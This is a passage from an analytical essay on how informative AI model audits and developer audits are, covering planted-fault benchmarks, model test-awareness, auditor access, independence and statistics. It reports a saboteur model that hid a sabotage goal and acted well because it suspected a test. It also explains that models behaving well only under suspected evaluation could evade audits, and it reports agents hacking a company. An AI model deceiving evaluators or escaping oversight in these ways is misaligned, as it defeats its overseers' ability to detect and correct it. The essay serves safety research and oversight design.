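How researchers plant a fault affects how easy it is to find. In *AuditBench*, the agent did best on models that had learned their faults from documents describing them and had been trained less strongly not to confess. Averaged across the tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on these models. It did worst on models that had learned their faults from example conversations and had been trained more strongly not to confess, with an average success rate of 22.2%. No tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points on these hardest models.

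*How to train your model organism*, a 2026 study of medical models with planted biases, helps explain such differences. An auditing agent that could only question the models did better when their written reasoning openly used the bias, with a correlation of 0.79. The agent has much less evidence to work with when a model never writes down the reason for its choice.

A technique that reveals one model's hidden aim may not work on another model with the same aim. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the chatbot with the secret aim on Llama 3.3 70B. One questioning technique had drawn information about the aim from the original in 11.4% of samples, but it almost never worked on the copy.

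Natural faults could be harder to find than planted ones, because planting a fault tends to change a small, recognisable part of the model, while a natural fault may be spread more widely. They could also be easier to find, because a model with a natural fault needn't have been trained to hide it. Nobody knows which planted faults resemble those that auditors will encounter in the strongest models.

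Kane and colleagues provide some of the best evidence on this point, since they also tested two natural faults. Google's Gemma 3 27B tends to express distress in long conversations, and Qwen3.6-35B sometimes claims to have run code it hasn't run. When only 5% of the trainable parameters could change, training on false claims about code brought Qwen to 64% of the level it reached with full training. Equally limited training on two faults that an earlier search had not found in Qwen, angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, brought it to 0%. But the researchers knew about the natural faults before they started. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that researchers know a model's hidden aim only if they planted it, so they have no known answer to check against for a model in public use.

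The auditors in these tests also knew there might be something to find. The *AuditBench* agent was told to identify a planted fault, and Talaei and colleagues adapted one agent's instructions so that it would look for hidden preferences. Bricken and colleagues found that an agent told exactly which behaviour to test for distinguished models with that behaviour from models without it in 88% of runs. An auditor in a routine examination has no such hint and may give up sooner.

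Faults may also be far less common in practice than in these tests. If so, a larger share of auditors' flags would be false alarms in routine examinations, even if the auditors were just as accurate.

### When the model recognises the test

In Treutlein and colleagues' test, a made-up employee demanded that one of the saboteurs release another AI model without permission. In its private reasoning, the saboteur referred to a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic, asked whether the situation was "real or a test", and noted that refusing might earn it more freedom later. It then refused, and someone who saw only the refusal would have counted it as good behaviour.

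Faulty models' ability to recognise tests weakens a clean verdict much more than it weakens a flag. Suppose an auditor normally flags 90% of faulty models and 5% of sound ones, but half of the faulty models now recognise every test and behave like sound ones during it.

| | No model recognises the tests | Half of the faulty models do |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty models flagged | 90% | 47.5% |
| Likelihood ratio of a flag | 18 | 9.5 |
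| Likelihood ratio of a clean verdict | 0.11 | 0.55 |

A flag is still strong evidence of a fault, but a clean verdict now cuts the odds of a fault by less than half, down from almost nine-tenths.

Current models recognise some tests. In October 2025, Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had said it suspected it was being tested in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated assessment. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, its published report on the model's tests, found that the model said this significantly more often than earlier models had. An auditor can discount a test if the model says it is being tested, but Anthropic's card for the stronger Claude Mythos 5 describes that model's awareness of tests as "significant, and not always verbalized".

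Anthropic used a tool that turns Claude's internal activity into text to estimate how often Claude believes it is being tested but doesn't say so. It found signs of this 16% of the time in a test of destructive behaviour, 26% on a set of programming problems, and less than 1% in real conversations. These estimates are rough because the tool's text sometimes includes made-up details.

If a faulty model behaved well only in the 16% or 26% of tests that it recognised, an auditor who ran hundreds of tests would still have plenty of chances to catch it. A model that misbehaves only when it is sure the situation is real would be much harder to catch, because even a slight suspicion that it was being tested would make it behave well. Treutlein and colleagues say that a saboteur could escape their audit this way. Anthropic has tried to make its tests harder to distinguish from real use, partly by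 giving the auditing agent resources from real deployments.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that a model with no observed failures may still be unreliable in some settings. Developers' internal monitoring also has gaps, so it may not catch what the tests miss.

### A sound model from an unsound developer

Testing a model also can't establish that its developer is sound. Even a perfect test wouldn't show whether the developer protects the model from thieves, who could retrain it for their own purposes, or whether managers would delay a release after a bad result. The verdict also applies only to the version the auditor tested. Beech, the invented developer whose framework allows it to release major updates untested, could pass an honest test of its model in January and release a dangerous update in March.

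## Under what conditions would audits of AI developers be informative?

Outsiders can learn something about a developer from an audit verdict only if a worse developer would probably have received a worse verdict. That depends on what the developer claims, what the auditor can see, who the auditor depends on, and what reaches the public. In this section, an unsound developer is one that later has a serious safety failure. The best-known recent such failure was in July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents hacked the software company Hugging Face over several days.

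### A claim that could be false

According to Brundage and colleagues, outsiders mostly measure AI models rather than verify developers' claims, partly because the claims are too vague to verify. If a developer says its chatbot has "robust protections" against helping people make pathogens, hardly any test result would contradict the claim.

Suppose the developer says instead that fewer than 1% of expert attempts to get such help will succeed. An auditor who makes 300 attempts without success can rule out a rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence, as long as the attempts are as good as a real attacker's. Ten successes in 300 attempts would be strong evidence that the claim is false.

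*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Apollo Research, which studies deceptive AI, is about to assess four claims about OpenAI's models: that training did not encourage them to subvert human control, that strong tests do not provoke subversion, that the models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. One clear case in OpenAI's logs would refute the claim about internal use. The claim about strong tests is less precise because someone has to decide which tests count as strong.

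Before an audit begins, two outsiders could separately write down what evidence would disprove a claim. If their answers differ widely, the verdict will depend too much on how the auditor reads the claim.

### Enough access to refute it

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which differ mainly in how much the auditor has to take on trust. The costs below are their rough estimates.

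| Level | Access | What the auditor can detect | What the auditor can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Usually a few weeks of testing a model from outside, with some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Deliberate concealment, or practices that differ from the documents | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2 | Months, with internal records and staff interviews | Careless practices and cherry-picked test results | Undisclosed training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
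| 3 | Years, with full access to all models and authority to examine anything | Most concealment, including major undisclosed training runs | Collusion, or tampering with the monitoring tools | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous, with several independent teams and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

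They recommend level 1 as a minimum and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In January 2026, they thought levels 3 and 4 might become feasible during 2027 if heavy investment began soon.

The right level of audit depends on the claim. A few weeks of testing from outside could refute a claim about pathogens, but not a claim that the developer has no secret models. Brundage and colleagues warn of "portfolio blindness", in which an auditor correctly approves the main public model but does not examine a riskier internal one.

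OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, gives an idea of the access developers may grant. It names four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests, with access to a handful of models and their unedited reasoning. Transluce can ask for more access during the review, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

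On the scale above, Apollo's access seems close to level 2, and Transluce's is somewhere between levels 1 and 2. Both have deeper access than most outside testers have had, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, and Transluce says its access is not comparable to that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expects to make the assessments deeper over time.

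Auditors also need enough time and staff to use their access. After the Hugging Face hack, two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had six days at OpenAI's offices. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered much worse than a human researcher's. They still helped to reveal the scale of the hack, but if they had found no problems in six days, that would have been only weak evidence that none existed.

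A model may look safer than it is to auditors working inside an AI company. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports Transluce's finding that models tend to answer more cautiously when they think they are talking to an AI company's employee. The average effect was small, but auditors should still run some tests that look like an ordinary customer's requests.

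Readers can judge whether an auditor had enough access by asking what it would have seen if the claim had been false. They also need to know what the developer refused to show. Transluce plans to publish what it requested and which requests OpenAI declined. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to count an unjustified refusal against the developer, as financial auditors do.

### What employees can say

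Employees can tell an auditor what the documents leave out, but only if they feel free to talk. In early October 2026, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed said the company had punished them for speaking out about safety or working with outsiders.

One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face hack. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that the only reason OpenAI gave him was the way he had communicated with METR, and that it gave this reason only orally. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. Mikita Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing the company's intellectual property. Jasmine Wang said OpenAI had dismissed her for accessing an executive's email.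 She said she had once needed the access for work and couldn't get the IT department to remove it.

According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI said that all three employees had broken its rules on sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. The company said it does not dismiss people for raising concerns and was still committed to bringing in outside evaluators. METR declined to comment. OpenAI made few details public, so outsiders can't tell which account is right.

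Auditors may lose information in either case, because employees who aren't sure what they're allowed to say will probably say less. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the three researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations.

Under the terms of Apollo's assessment of OpenAI, if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantial with them. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. These rules keep rumours out of the report, but they discourage anyone who wants to report a problem without the company knowing. An anonymous survey could show how many employees would tell an auditor about a serious fault.

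### An auditor with nothing to lose

In Gujarat, auditors reported more honestly when plants could neither choose nor pay them. AI evaluators also depend on developers for access to future models, which Brundage and colleagues think may lead them to soften their findings. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, but it needs OpenAI's cooperation for the broader assessment it hopes to do in early 2027.

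There are few evaluators to choose from. Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialist non-profits and government institutes employed only a few hundred people full-time to evaluate the most advanced AI. METR had between 21 and 50 staff and Apollo 15 to 20, while Britain's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Evaluators outside government generally rely on a mix of philanthropy and payments from developers. Apollo has announced that it is changing from a non-profit into a public benefit corporation, a type of company that also has a stated public purpose. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion but Goodfire declined. An evaluator that a developer might want to buy still has a reason to stay on good terms with that developer.

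In some other fields, auditors must be careful if a single client provides more than 10% or 15% of their fees. An auditor that worked only for the six companies in the White House accord and charged them equally would get 17% of its income from each, so it would need other clients or a looser rule.

Brundage and colleagues list other possible sources of money, including insurers, business customers and a levy on the industry, but they recommend more research instead of choosing one. Insurers want accurate assessments of the harm they would have to pay for, but some refuse to cover harm from AI at all. Of these sources, a levy would come closest to the system in Gujarat if a regulator also assigned the auditors. At $1 million each, level 2 audits of six developers would cost $6 million a year.

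A public register of audits would show whether evaluators who criticise a developer later lose work or access, but not whether they are friends with its staff. Krywko quotes the legal scholar Lilian Edwards, who calls working alongside a company's staff "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

### Someone who repeats the tests

Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, that could inspect audits and withdraw accreditation. It should read auditors' files and also repeat a random sample of their tests, as engineers did in Gujarat.

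Repeating a test should be easier with AI models than with factory emissions, because emissions change from day to day while a stored copy of a model stays the same. An inspector could run the same test on the same copy enough times to average out the randomness in the model's answers. Inspectors can't repeat a staff interview exactly, but they could interview other employees about the same event.

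### Grades and publication

A pass from a shallow audit can look the same as a pass from a deep one. Suppose both audits wrongly flag 5% of sound developers, but the shallow audit catches 30% of unsound ones and the deep audit catches 80%. A pass lowers the odds that a developer is unsound by about a quarter if the audit was shallow and by about four-fifths if it was deep. Readers therefore need to know the assurance level as well as the conclusion. They would learn more from a separate grade or probability for each claim. If developers with good grades later do no better on repeated tests than those with poor grades, the grades are not informative.

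Developers have often had a say in what evaluators publish. When METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's experiments on whether criminals could retrain its model gpt-oss-120b for dangerous purposes, OpenAI had to approve METR's account before it was published. According to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions from the Hugging Face investigation beyond what the report noted. Such a statement helps readers decide how far to trust a redacted report.

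The agreements from November 2026 give evaluators more freedom, with some large exceptions. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information but can't object to a finding just because it is unfavourable. Transluce controls what its report says, but it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The public may therefore learn nothing from Transluce about models that are more capable and less restricted than the ones on sale. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full version of Transluce's report.

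According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. This delay is sensible if publication would help an attacker, but the report should still describe the original fault, so that readers can tell a developer that needed an outsider to find it from one that never had it. Evaluators could also announce every audit when it starts, so that outsiders would notice if a report never appeared.

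### An expiry date

If each update to a model has a 5% chance of introducing a serious fault, there is a 46% chance that at least one of 12 updates will do so. An audit verdict from before those updates would be weak evidence about the updated model.

Brundage and colleagues propose "live certification", in which each verdict lists the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and its safety settings. A material change would suspend or downgrade the verdict pending review. An inspector could detect changes by comparing the model that customers use with the one the auditor tested. Deciding which changes are material is harder. Auditors would never finish if they had to review every small adjustment, but developers could change a great deal between audits if only a new model triggered a review.

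### Would private verifiers meet these conditions?

Andrew Freedman, who runs the non-profit Fathom, wants the government to set safety outcomes and license private organisations to verify that developers achieve them. Developers that chose to take part would get some protection from lawsuits. Verifiers that failed to ensure the required outcomes could lose their licences. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic proposed something similar in 2023, though their private regulators could also penalise developers. Supporters expect competition between verifiers to improve the science of measuring safety.

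Scholl, in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, argues that government-approved verifiers would compete on speed, price and leniency. Scholl's main example is the credit-rating agencies, which the government had also approved and which gave top ratings to risky mortgage securities before 2008. Penalties for bad verification may be small or late. The accountants of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed, paid a fine of just $745,000.

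Customers may not demand strict verification either. Brundage and colleagues point out that manufacturers pay for independent product tests when people avoid untested products. But someone buying a toaster has good reason to worry about fire, while a company buying an AI model may not care much about cyberattacks on strangers. Scholl notes that some customers might prefer a lenient verifier because the developers it checks could spend more effort on useful features.

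A regulator could assign verifiers at random and still keep them competing by giving more developers to the verifiers that did best on repeated tests. Scholl thinks random assignment would remove the competition that is supposed to make verifiers better, but under this scheme they would compete on accuracy instead of for clients' approval. This would only work if the regulator could score their accuracy reliably.

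The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* adds conditions on what assessors examine and whom they serve, because a badly designed system could overlook the most important ways AI causes harm, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect companies more than the public. The paper's example is New York City's law on hiring tools, which was apparently too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. Protection from lawsuits makes these conditions more important, because people could find it harder to get compensation for harm that a verifier missed.

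### Why developers' failures won't settle the matter soon

Freedman's plan would judge verifiers by safety outcomes, but there are too few large developers for that to work quickly. If auditors examined six developers every year for five years, and serious failures followed three of the 30 verdicts, there would be only three failures to judge the verifiers by.

| | Failure | No failure | All |
|---|---|---|---|
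| Flag | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Clean verdict | 1 | 24 | 25 |
| All | 3 | 27 | 30 |

The auditors flagged two of the three failures (67%) and three of the other 27 cases (11%), so the likelihood ratio of a flag is 6. But if they had picked five cases at random, they would have caught at least two of the failures about 6% of the time:

(3 × 2,925 + 351) ÷ 142,506 ≈ 6.4%

The bottom number counts the ways to choose five cases from 30. The top number counts the choices that include exactly two failures, plus those that include all three. If one of the two flagged failures had happened to a developer with a clean verdict instead, the likelihood ratio would have been 2.25, and picking five cases at random would have done at least as well 43% of the time.

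Even the 6% is too favourable to the auditors, because it is calculated as if the 30 cases were unrelated. If one careless developer received all five flags and had two of the three failures, someone who picked one developer at random and flagged it every year would match the auditors' record one time in six.

Five more years with the same pattern would reduce the original 6% to about 0.5%, but by then the models and auditors would have changed. Splitting the developers among several verifiers would leave even fewer cases for judging each verifier.

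Counting smaller incidents would provide more data. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general has sued OpenAI over what he says were 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". But OpenAI had been searching its agents' past activity and notifying organisations the agents had affected. A developer that didn't search would seem safer, so researchers would have to search every developer's records equally thoroughly.

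### Faster ways to test the auditors

Researchers can get far more data by scoring auditors' verdicts on individual claims instead of whole companies. If six developers each make 40 specific claims, auditors will have 240 verdicts in the first year. Suppose 24 of the claims are false, and auditors flag 16 of the false claims and 24 of the 216 true ones. The likelihood ratio is again 6, but flagging claims at random would do this well less than once in a million tries. Someone still has to determine which claims are false, perhaps by investigating a random sample in depth. Several claims from one developer may also be false for the same reason, which makes the evidence weaker than 240 independent cases. This method tests whether auditors can check claims, but not whether developers with accurate claims cause fewer disasters.

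Duplicate audits would show whether a verdict depends on who gives it. OpenAI's four assessors are mostly studying different questions, so their reports will not show this. OpenAI could ask two of them to examine the same claim with the same access and without seeing each other's work. The two assessors should also use different AI tools. If both rely on the same model to read thousands of transcripts, they may agree because the model misses the same evidence for both.

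Researchers have planted faults in models to test auditors, and the same could be done in a company's records. A regulator and one or two trusted employees might add 20 faults, such as a release without the required approval or a test result from the wrong version of a model. They would keep these records separate from the ones staff use to make decisions. If the auditor found 14 of the 20, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate would run from about 46% to 88%. If the auditor had instead been tested on three real failures and caught two, the interval would run from 9% to 99%. The auditor should also examine some records without planted faults.

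Auditors could also record forecasts before anyone knows the answer. Brundage and colleagues recommend registering an audit's questions, measures and criteria for success in advance, so that auditors can't adjust them to fit the results. An auditor could go further and state, for each of 50 systems, the chance that a second team will find a serious fault. The usual score is the square of the gap between the stated chance and the result, with a fault counted as 1 and no fault as 0, so lower is better. An auditor who says 80% scores 0.04 if the team finds a fault and 0.64 if it doesn't. If the team finds faults in 20% of the systems, someone who says 20% every time will average 0.16, and an auditor who can't beat that has added no information beyond the base rate. The second team should start before the developer sees the forecasts, or the developer could fix a fault and make a good forecast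 look wrong.
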